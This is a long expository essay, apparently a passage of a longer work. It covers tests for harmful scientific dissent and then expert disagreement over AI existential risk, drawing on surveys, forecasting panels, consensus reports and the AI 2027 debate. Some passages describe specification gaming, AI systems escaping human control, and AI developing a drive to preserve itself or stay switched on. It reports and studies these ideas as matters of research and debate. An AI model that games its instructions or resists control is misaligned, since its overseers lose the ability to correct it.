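Biddle and Leuschner look for a test that separates harmful dissent from useful dissent, and they reject two simple ones. The first is whether the dissenter is looking for a particular result. This isn't necessarily wrong, since scientists working within an established theory do it all the time. The second is whether the dissenter wants money or fame. Such motives can help divide researchers among rival approaches, as they do in Kitcher's models. Motives are also hard to prove, and some climate skeptics sincerely believe what they say.

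One test for harmful dissent uses inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence scientists should require depends on how serious a mistake would be. For example, they should be surer that a drug has no serious side effects than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

Research on bisphenol A, an industrial chemical, shows how interests can shift the balance between raising false alarms and missing real dangers. In one review, 90% of government-funded studies of low doses linked it to health problems, but none of the industry-funded studies did. Bisphenol A is toxic because it resembles estrogen, yet some of the industry studies used a strain of rat that is unusually insensitive to estrogen. Using these rats made a false alarm less likely but greatly increased the chance of missing a real danger.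 It also broke toxicologists' rule to use animals that respond to the kind of substance being tested.

According to Biddle and Leuschner, dissent from a claim harms inquiry if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. Wrongly rejecting the claim would probably have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established standards.
3. The research avoids risks to producers at the expense of risks to the public.
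4. Those two kinds of risk fall largely on different people.

None of the conditions mentions wasted time or fear. According to Biddle and Leuschner, research that meets the conditions leads to harm because, in today's society, powerful interests spread it and use it to attack scientists. A bad paper denying Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative would do little damage, because no industry would lose money if Einstein was right.

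*On Epistemically Detrimental Dissent* (2016) argues that severe consequences and outside agendas are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to be harmful, and that the harm comes from skewed science combined with effective publicity. This explains the harm more directly, because a skewed study doesn't waste anyone's time if it goes unread. But an official who waited to see how widely a study spread might identify the problem too late.

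### Miller's amendment

People who deny that HIV causes AIDS don't meet the third condition, because drug companies profit from treating AIDS. People who question the safety of childhood vaccines don't meet it either. Biddle and Leuschner never said their test would catch every case, but it is much less useful if it misses these.

Miller therefore proposes three broader conditions, any one of which makes dissent inappropriate. The first is that its supporters produced or promoted it by a politically illegitimate process, such as massive lobbying. The second is that acting on it imposes risks on people unjustly. The third is that the research uses standards of evidence that can't support meaningful conclusions or that rule out an unwelcome result in advance. In 2001, for example, an industry researcher tested corn that had been genetically modified to contain a toxin against rootworms. After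 eight days, almost all the ladybugs that ate it had died. The researcher then ran another experiment, stopped recording after seven days and concluded that the corn was safe for ladybugs.

The condition about unjust risks is hard to apply when the two sides disagree about the risks. HIV deniers claim that AIDS drugs cause the symptoms, so each side thinks the other is endangering patients. Miller argues that officials should use the majority's estimate of the risks if knowledge best explains the consensus and something like money or personal investment best explains the dissent. He thinks this is true of HIV, and attributes the dissent to a few scientists' investment in their own theory and to political support. Thabo Mbeki, then president of South Africa, based public health policy on the deniers' view.

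### A clear case and a doubtful one

The tobacco companies' dissent fails both tests, but the verdict on the hockey stick's critics is much less certain.

| | Tobacco companies on smoking | McIntyre and McKitrick on the hockey stick |
|---|---|---|
| Severe consequences if the dissent is wrong | Yes | Depends on which claim they are rejecting |
| Violates established standards | Yes | Disputed |
| Protects producers at the public's expense | Yes | Protects some producers and hurts others |
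| Risks fall on different people | Yes | Largely |
| Best explanation of the dissent | Money | Unclear |

McIntyre and McKitrick's papers criticized one graph. Ice cores, boreholes and thermometers would still show warming without it, so the stakes are much lower than if the papers counted as dissent from human-caused warming.

The second condition is difficult too. Honest people sometimes use the wrong data by mistake. Biddle and Leuschner say that the later paper broke a basic rule by discarding a signal as noise. Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann object, in work that Miller discusses, that the two sides in such disputes disagree about what is signal and what is noise. They also point out that climate skepticism helps fossil fuel companies but hurts alternative energy companies, and that the IPCC's chair from 2002 to 2015 was a director of one.

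Miller's question about the best explanation doesn't settle whether the criticism was legitimate. Knowledge may well explain the consensus on warming, but we can infer little from this about why two people doubted a particular graph, and Biddle and Leuschner don't claim that anyone paid the critics. It is safer to conclude that the papers were wrong and that politicians misused them than that the criticism was illegitimate.

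### The case against targeting dissenters

de Melo-Martín and Intemann, in *The Fight Against Doubt*, argue that the proposed criteria for identifying bad dissent are all flawed, and that the usual ways of fighting it don't work and could make things worse. In Miller's summary, they think a satisfactory test must reliably catch inappropriate dissent without also catching legitimate dissent. An earlier article of theirs, *Who's Afraid of Dissent?*, calls targeting dissent "misguided and dangerous". If scientists see colleagues accused of manufacturing doubt, they may keep sound objections to themselves, and campaigns against bad dissent would then have the same chilling effect as the attacks on Mann.

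The case of John Lykoudis, the Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics, shows why this is a serious worry. Suppose an official in 1960 had asked what best explained his dissent. Several kinds of evidence seemed to support the acid theory, including Palmer's biopsies and the relief patients got from antacids. Lykoudis also had an obvious personal investment in his treatment. An official applying Miller's test would probably have decided to ignore him.

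Miller considers a similar objection about Copernicus and answers that neither Copernicus nor his opponents knew whether the earth moved. He could say the same about ulcers, but the official in 1960 could not easily have found out that the consensus wasn't based on knowledge.

Looking for corporate money behind the dissenters also isn't enough to identify harmful dissent, because companies often support the majority. *Dissent in science* gives the example of pesticide manufacturers, whose funding leads many scientists to favor pesticides, so the few who question pesticides become the dissenters.

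Intemann and de Melo-Martin's *Fighting Doubt by Promoting Warranted Trust* instead proposes building warranted trust between scientists and laypeople, so that bad dissent does less damage. Someone with good reason to trust climate scientists is less likely to change their mind because of one contrary paper. Scientists would also have to deserve that trust, for instance by disclosing who funds them. Miller agrees that dealing with the causes of bad dissent may be better than targeting the dissenters, but says this isn't always practicable. Trust can take years to build, and an official may have to decide this month which scientists to rely on.

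The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because an official can decline to rely on a study without stopping anyone from publishing it. Revealing that a tobacco company paid for a study doesn't stop the researchers from speaking either. A journal editor or an employer could do more harm with the tests, by using them to end a critic's career.

### Misleading people with true results

Propaganda can use good research, so tests for bad research can miss it. Weatherall and colleagues studied this kind of propaganda by adding policy makers and a propagandist to Zollman's network model. The policy makers initially doubt the better of two treatments, and each learns from some of the scientists. The propagandist sees every scientist's results and, without fabricating any, tells all the policy makers about the ones that happen to favor the worse treatment.

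Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one cures 55%, and 20 scientists each try the new one on 10 patients. On average they see 110 cures and 90 failures, or 20 more cures than failures. But in about five of the studies, fewer than half the patients recover. The propagandist reports only those studies, which together have about 16 more failures than cures.

A policy maker using Bayes' rule in this example needs only the difference between the number of cures and the number of failures. If she listens to five scientists, they report about five more cures than failures, but the propagandist reports 16 more failures than cures, so the new treatment looks worse. If she listens to all 20 scientists, they report 20 more cures than failures, which outweighs the propagandist's 16.

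That is why more communication helps here, whereas in Zollman's model it could spread a run of bad luck. A policy maker with few sources depends mostly on what the propagandist selects. In many simulations, the scientists correctly agreed on the better treatment while the policy makers became almost certain that the worse one was better. The example counts some unfavorable studies twice, once from the scientist and once from the propagandist. Weatherall and colleagues found that preventing this double counting weakened the propagandist, especially against policy makers with many sources, but didn't change the overall pattern.

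Larger studies also help. With 10 patients per study, about 26% of studies would make the new treatment look worse, but with 1,000 patients, fewer than 0.1% would. More scientists may not help. A policy maker who can listen to only five of them gains nothing from the rest, while the propagandist gets more misleading results to choose from.

A propagandist who pays for research therefore benefits from keeping the studies small. One study of 1,000 patients would almost certainly favor the new treatment. But 1,000 studies of one patient each would produce about 550 cures, which the propagandist could hide while publishing the roughly 450 failures. Selectively sharing other people's results is often even more effective, and it is cheaper and harder to detect.

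Journalists can unintentionally have a milder version of the same effect. From 1949 to 1987, American broadcasters had to cover controversial topics in a balanced way, and Oreskes and Conway argue that the tobacco industry used this rule to get its science on the air. In the simulations, policy makers' beliefs were never more accurate, and were often less accurate, when a journalist always reported one result for each side than when the journalist reported two results at random.

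Zollman's doctors sometimes benefited from a longer disagreement, but a longer disagreement also gives a propagandist more time to collect misleading results. A field that keeps a debate open for good scientific reasons may therefore help the propagandist. When the propagandist has the advantage, the public does better if scientists agree quickly.

The simulated policy makers do not account for the possibility that someone is selecting the evidence. Real policy makers could discount what a company tells them, though Weatherall and colleagues warn that some reasonable-looking rules for discounting unreliable sources can lead to lasting polarization.

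In *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, Holman and Bruner model a scientific community with a biased member whose experiments are slanted toward the worse option. The other scientists never all reach the truth. Weatherall and colleagues note that in this model, too, honest scientists do best when they are highly connected, because they can compare many people's results and may notice that one person's are odd, particularly if the studies are large. One remedy Holman and Bruner explore is to let scientists choose whom to trust.

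A company can bias a field even if every researcher in it is honest. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how this happened with drugs for irregular heartbeats. Some cardiologists judged the drugs by whether they made the heartbeat regular, which took days or weeks to test. Others counted deaths, which took years and cost far more. Drug companies funded the first group, whose members published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. In 1989 a large trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. By one estimate they had killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

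The companies didn't need to change anyone's mind, because the researchers they funded already held these views. Companies don't need to change minds in Holman and Bruner's simulation either. Their money helps researchers who already use the methods they prefer to become more productive. New scientists tend to learn their methods from the most productive researchers, so those methods spread. Public grants can make this worse if they also go to the most productive researchers.

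The companies had helped create a consensus in favor of the drugs, and the cautious cardiologists around Bernard Lown at Harvard had become the dissenters. Anyone who looked for bias only among the dissenters would have missed the companies' influence.

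## What agreement and disagreement among AI experts show about AI risk

No estimate of the danger from AI has the support of nearly all the experts, so it is hard to say who the dissenters are. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites two extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and thinks the chance is effectively zero. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) count a catastrophe as existential if humanity could never recover its full potential, so the term covers humanity's permanent loss of power as well as its extinction.

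Much of the worry is about losing control. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) uses "loss of control" for scenarios in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Such systems could kill people without hating them. In a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thought it more probable that such a machine "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other goal. Other researchers fear a slower process, in which humans lose influence over one institution after another.

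Some researchers who have worked at the leading AI companies give high estimates of the risk from AI. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, thinks the chance of extinction within a decade is above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, says about 50% but gives no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly says 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), which collects these estimates, points out that they rest on different assumptions.

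*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) claims a "broad consensus in the field" that misaligned AI is a significant threat that people should address, while the *Singapore Consensus* reports that experts disagree about how likely a loss of control is. Both could be right, since someone who puts the risk at 3% may still think it deserves attention. In Field's survey, 77% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, which is a large majority but not a consensus.

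### Recent surveys and panels

Researchers have surveyed AI experts about the long-term future for more than a decade. Müller and Bostrom sent a short questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Respondents expected superintelligence to arrive less than 30 years after machines reached roughly human ability.

In the fall of 2023, the research group AI Impacts carried out the largest survey. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the group invited about 20,000 researchers, of whom 2,778 (about 14%) took part. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but in spring 2026 users of a prediction market set up by DismalScientist (2024) were still waiting for the results.

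The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, runs a newer source of expert opinion called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The institute regularly asks the panel's computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy researchers for forecasts, and compares them with those of superforecasters and the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the forecasts about catastrophe that the panel gave in May and June 2026.

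*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for three rounds in late 2025. Some nominated themselves. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 20% completed the survey.

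| Who answered | What AI might cause | By when | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | No date | 5% (median), 16% (mean) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | The death of more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 | 0.3% (median) |
| | | 2050 | 2% (median) |
| | | 2100 | 5% (median) |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage from one event | 2050 | 62% (median) |
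| Delphi experts, 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |

The first row includes only 1,321 researchers because AI Impacts gave the others different versions of the question, not because they skipped it. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a standard question answered it.

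### One word for different outcomes

Miller's first condition for trusting a consensus is that the experts mean the same thing by their terms. The table's estimates of 0.3% and 21.5% are both for a "catastrophe" by 2030, but the second is about 70 times the first. Much of the gap probably comes from the definitions. One requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, roughly 800 million people, while the other can be met by $100 billion of damage, which a cyberattack could do without killing anyone.

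The LEAP experts' answers about smaller disasters support this explanation. They gave a 62% chance of an AI event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would occur by 2031. Multiplying these gives about 16% by 2031, not far from the Delphi figure. The comparison is rough because 50 deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, but it suggests that the two panels disagree less than their headline figures imply.

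People also change the meaning of estimates when they repeat them. According to *An International Agreement*, Dario Amodei put the chance that things go "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilization as a whole at 10% to 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to him a 25% estimate for human extinction. These are different claims, because things could go catastrophically wrong for civilization without humans going extinct.

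Even "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) changes meaning between surveys. Field defined it as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks in every desk job, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. An AI system could meet Field's definition years before it met the Institute's.

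But definitions can't account for all of the disagreement. The 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey read the same words, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

### Agreement among 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The human researchers' answers varied five times as much. Most models also agreed on the cause, naming loss of control in 88% of their answers.

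The models might well answer "about 10%" whether the real danger was large or small, so their agreement fails Goldman's test for the same reason as the agreement of a guru's followers. Developers train the models on many of the same texts, including published surveys of AI researchers, and the models mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. It would therefore be a serious mistake to count 241 models as 241 opinions, though an outsider might take the same agreement among human experts for a fairly impressive consensus.

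The newest models' estimates were even closer together than those of older models. Kauk considers whether newer models might be starting to understand their own abilities, which could make their estimates better grounded. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, did give higher estimates, typically rising from about 7% at the cheap end to 13% at the expensive end. But newer models may also agree because they share more training data, and Kauk's experiment can't separate the two explanations. Training a model without the published estimates and checking whether it still gave 10% could help.

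Human experts share sources too. Hinton trained many of the scientists behind the AI boom of the 2010s, and most of the safety researchers in Field's sample had attended the same fellowship in Cambridge. In the Delphi study, the experts saw the whole panel's answers before they revised their own. This clears up misunderstandings but also means the final answers aren't independent.

Shared training hasn't led AI experts to the same conclusion about risk, as the disagreement between Hinton and LeCun shows. Experts are more likely to copy their views from one another within each camp. A hundred researchers who learned to worry from the same two or three books provide less evidence than a hundred who reached that view independently, and the same is true of a hundred engineers who learned from their colleagues to dismiss the risk.

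### Different kinds of evidence

Thermometers, tree rings and ice cores record warming that has already happened. Nobody can measure a permanent loss of control over AI in this way, so experts have to rely on indirect evidence, which is mixed.

Some evidence about AI risk comes from tests of existing systems. Grey and Segerie say that researchers already see early examples of specification gaming, in which an AI system does what its instructions literally require while defeating their purpose. These examples support the claim that AI can pursue goals nobody intended, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people would notice and correct the problem in time.

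The *Singapore Consensus* quotes another expert report, which found "broad consensus" in 2025 that general-purpose AI lacked the capabilities for a loss of control. AI has advanced so quickly since then that this finding can't settle whether current AI has them.

Experts also draw opposite lessons from the history of technology. LeCun points out that people have always found countermeasures to dangerous inventions. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has ever kept complex software free of bugs indefinitely, and that one bug might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues found more disagreement about risks with no track record, such as misaligned AI, than about risks like cybercrime, where experts can start from known losses.

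*An International Agreement* bases its case for a consensus on a signed statement, quotations from prominent people and a survey. These are reasonable evidence of what experts think, but they can't replace the evidence experts need to know whether they are right.

### Money and careers

Each side accuses the other of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who divides people who warn about AI into naive ideologues and "self-interested opportunists", such as company heads who hope regulation will keep out competitors. One could just as easily accuse an AI investor of playing down the danger because regulation would cost him money.

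If money explained experts' views, those in industry should differ noticeably from those elsewhere. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the early forecasts of the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals on its panel. But those forecasts were mostly about AI's progress and effects, and someone might be objective about progress but not about extinction.

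Field found a much larger difference between safety researchers and everyone else. Participants rated the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Industry professionals averaged 3.57, academics 3.27, and safety researchers 1.57. Safety researchers may be biased because their jobs depend on the risk being real, but people who are already worried are also more likely to choose those jobs. The sample included about ten safety researchers at most, so the size of the difference is also uncertain.

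Some people have also spoken against their apparent interests. Hinton, who puts the risk at 50%, left Google so he could talk about it freely. Hubinger and Williams work for companies that could lose a great deal if governments took their estimates seriously, although calling a product dangerously powerful might also be good advertising. Interests also don't explain why independent academics disagree so widely.

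### Who is an expert on something that hasn't happened?

AI risk has no obvious group of experts to consult. By contrast, when Israel's government asked physicists how to end a lockdown, epidemiologists would clearly have been a better choice. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, who know how to build AI systems but may never have studied the arguments about their dangers. In Field's survey, 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find some of the same things useful, such as staying switched on.

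The least concerned people in Field's survey knew the least about basic AI safety concepts. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain these concepts better. That may be right, but the correlation could also arise because people who find the danger implausible don't read about it. Safety researchers, for their part, knew somewhat less than the others about ordinary machine learning.

Other samples favor other kinds of expertise. The Delphi study required at least two years in a relevant role, such as AI research or governance, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried. In an early round of LEAP, described in *Wave 2* (2025), only 63 of the 277 experts were computer scientists, and 97 worked at policy think tanks.

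The choice of sample can change the answer a great deal. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), researchers asked an audience at Harvard almost the same question as in the 2023 survey. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the AI researchers' median. The event had attracted people interested in the subject, and the question specified that AI development would be unimpeded. AI had also advanced for two more years.

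Low response rates create the same problem less obviously. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the AI Impacts survey because he thought many of its questions assumed that AI was an existential threat. If other skeptics did the same, the survey overstated the field's concern. AI Impacts compared the demographics of respondents and non-respondents, but you can't tell from a researcher's age or country what they would have said about extinction.

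### Where the arguments part

In a survey, Field found that experts' opinions about AI tend to cluster. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to believe that it won't have goals of its own, that someone can always switch it off, and that others exaggerate the dangers. People who see future AI as an uncontrollable agent expect it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and want to build it more slowly. The survey shows which beliefs go together, but not which of them people would have to change first.

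*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used several language models to break down the arguments guests made about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. The models split each argument into premises and labeled them as facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions or values. The study then compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and looked for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two sides settled their other disagreements.

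| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causal claims | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Current facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

The two sides therefore mostly accept the same facts and want the same thing, but disagree about how AI will develop and what it will do. LeCun and Yampolskiy are typical. Both think extinction would be unacceptable, but LeCun expects AI to improve gradually, with people's own AI assistants blocking manipulative systems much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy doubts that safety measures can keep up with systems that modify themselves, and stresses that extinction is irreversible. Much of their dispute would disappear if they agreed on whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up.

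Koçak and colleagues compared guests on one podcast, who aren't a representative sample of experts and mostly never debated each other. Human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented, but this tested the models' summaries, not their classification of the disagreements. Still, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* also traced disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs, in an experiment where 22 people argued about the question directly.

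Fisher and Severini go further, arguing that experts' technical knowledge has little to do with which side they take. In their view, people disagree because they have different pictures of how technology develops over the long run. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that every technology eventually stops improving, but thinks a better one always takes over, so overall progress keeps accelerating. Someone who doubts this can accept the same facts about computer chips but expect a very different century. Hinton, calling himself "mildly depressed", has even put the difference between optimists and pessimists down to temperament.

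If so, historians and philosophers can contribute, as Fisher and Severini suggest. But technical evidence still matters, because research can show whether a particular method keeps a particular system under control.

### How good have the forecasts been?

Experts have often underestimated how fast AI would improve. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Results published after the survey closed already suggested this forecast was much too low.

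In spring 2026 the panel predicted the length of the longest software task that AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The experts predicted 3.4 hours and the superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, a model from Anthropic reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

Not all forecasters underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group whose median forecasts for 2025 were mostly right on tests related to AI research. Three quarters of this group also thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform humans at every task would lead to something as bad as extinction. Their accuracy on one year's test scores shows that they understood the pace of progress, but not that they are right about the risk, which also depends on whether people can control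 such AI.

The most direct comparison comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts predicted long-term risks and answered 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Kauk notes that their estimates of existential risk differed roughly tenfold, so their similar records on short-term questions give no reason to prefer either group's estimate.

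Underestimating progress matters for the risk figures because both optimists and pessimists on the LEAP panel thought faster progress would be more dangerous. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow, 10% if it is rapid, and 5% without either assumption. Rapid progress here means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. So an expert with typical views who became certain of rapid progress would roughly double their estimate. That would still be far below Hinton's 50%, and to reach his figure they would also have to change their mind about how well people can control AI.

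*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the best AI systems equal or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading models for the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity, their median answers were 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050, compared with the experts' 0.3% and 2%. But Alexander points out that nobody yet knows how well this skill carries over to more unusual questions, and the models have probably read the experts' forecasts.

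Waiting won't settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction within ten years and another gives 1%. If everyone is still alive after ten years, someone who had trusted both equally should favor the second forecaster by only 52% to 48%. Williams's forecast of 70% within three years is easier to test. If three years passed safely with no regulation or slowdown, someone who had trusted Williams and a forecaster who said 1% equally should favor the other forecaster by about 77% to 23%. If governments did act, the forecast would go untested, because it applies only if they do nothing.

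## Whether AI risk researchers should seek agreement

The next few years may not show who is right about AI risk, so researchers have to decide whether to work toward a common position in the meantime or develop their rival views separately.

### A conference that would seek consensus

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) proposed that AI's leading research conference should help experts agree. Bommasani argued that governments can already draw on a lot of research and a few good summaries of it, but that no organization has an established way of turning the research into a consensus. NeurIPS received more than 25,000 submissions in 2025, yet important facts about AI's effects remained unclear.

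Bommasani's two examples are narrow and technical. European law requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but experts haven't agreed what those methods are. In the United States, an executive order under President Biden required developers to report safety tests for any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but researchers still dispute whether computing power is a good sign of danger. Bommasani wants experts to agree on which tests measure what they are supposed to measure and how much those tests cost. Politicians would then decide how much testing to demand.

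He takes the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his model. By his account, its authors argue until they reach a reasoned agreement and never vote. If they can't agree, they describe the uncertainty in standard terms tied to numerical probabilities. They may also set out alternative interpretations, and the reports include comments from dissenting authors or reviewers. Governments edit the summary line by line, but the scientists can veto changes.

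Bommasani concedes that this process can leave out or play down extreme possibilities, as the IPCC did with melting ice sheets, and that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. His model is therefore much better suited to questions about tests than about extinction.

He answers those who think AI researchers are too divided by arguing that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too, and that people who disagree can still agree on how to reduce their uncertainty. For example, experts dispute how dangerous it is for developers to release their models openly, but they largely agree that the question is how much a release would add to the existing danger.

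NeurIPS also depends heavily on money from the AI industry. Bommasani thinks conflict-of-interest rules can deal with this, as they do when the conference reviews papers. That seems optimistic given the heart drug case, where companies steered a whole field by funding researchers who sincerely preferred the companies' methods.

### What three groups of experts agreed on

On April 26, 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Eight experts had written a draft, which they revised over several rounds of comments. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025) recommends technical research on assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy ones, and monitoring and controlling them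 after release.

This agreement is very general. Someone who expects extinction and someone who mainly worries about unreliable chatbots could both support research in all three areas. The organizers left out policy, and explained how they used terms such as "artificial general intelligence" without claiming that their definitions were better than others. They don't describe a procedure for recording objections. Their list of things that rivals could benefit from sharing, such as the thresholds at which a risk requires action, may be more useful. Boeing and Airbus, for example, share safety information even though they compete.

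The 2025 International AI Safety Report had 96 expert authors, with advisers nominated by 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Bommasani calls it the best summary of the evidence, but points out that its main purpose was to bring together existing research, not to help experts reach new agreement. It could handle disagreement by describing it. On open models, for instance, it recorded agreement about the right question but disagreement about the answer.

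In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and told it to document both consensus and disagreement. The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) makes stronger claims than the Singapore document. Its 40 authors write that nobody has reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, and that the gap between AI's abilities and methods of managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". The summary gives no probability, so members could accept the word "may" even if they disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

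A disclaimer calls the report a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". This is joint acceptance in Gilbert's sense, and the panel is more candid about it than the geneticists were in 1956. But readers can't tell which points members rejected, or how many rejected each one. A published vote on each main finding would show this. The panel also makes no policy recommendations. According to Mila, the Montreal institute that panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded, this was to keep the panel's work from becoming politicized.

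Bommasani worries that parallel efforts will fragment expert opinion, but these three have nearly the opposite problem because they overlap. Bengio led the safety report, helped plan the Singapore meeting and co-chairs the UN panel. At least four other panel members also worked on the safety report, and the Singapore document builds on that report. An outsider shouldn't count the three documents as three independent opinions.

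### Two outlooks that resist a compromise

In April 2025 two groups published sharply different accounts of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen, described a scenario in which AI takes over AI research, improves rapidly and soon far surpasses humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", as important as electricity. They think its benefits and harms come from its use, which spreads slowly, so society has many chances to shape the results even if the technology improves quickly.

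In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to look for a position between the two outlooks, as many readers have done. Each outlook's causal assumptions support each other, so someone who takes half from each may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge". They add that if they are wrong, they are probably completely wrong.

The two sides disagree even about what their main disagreements are. Scott Alexander, another *AI 2027* author, thinks a central question is whether AI systems will be able to improve their own design. Narayanan and Kapoor barely mentioned this in their original essay because they think the main limits on AI's power lie outside the system, for example in how fast companies and laws can adapt. In reply, the AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their claims, including that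 people can control AI without aligning it (giving it the goals they intend).

Keeping the outlooks separate should make them easier to test. Kokotajlo and colleagues made concrete predictions and encouraged critics to state their disagreements publicly, so that people could judge years later who was right. Narayanan and Kapoor also made some predictions, for instance that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections. By 2026 the best systems equaled or beat top humans on traditional forecasting questions, which counts somewhat against their view. But they decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045, and say a breakthrough in AI's abilities shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of their view. That follows from their theory, but it makes the theory hard to refute before AI has transformed society.

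### Their common ground

In July 2025, members of both camps held a two-day workshop where they looked for a strong disagreement about the near future and, to their surprise, did not find one. That November they published 11 points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

Some of the points of agreement are conditional. The two camps agree that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. They also agree that things would not be normal if companies developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Neither side had to concede anything to agree on this, because they still disagree about whether that will happen. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave median dates for strong AGI of 2030, 2035 and 2033, while Narayanan and Kapoor didn't expect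 it anytime soon.

On policy, both camps also want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They agree that current AI shouldn't control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, and that a rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous. They disagree about what would be enough. *AI 2027* treats solving alignment as essential because it expects other ways of controlling AI to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think alignment is helpful but that other methods can provide much of the control needed.

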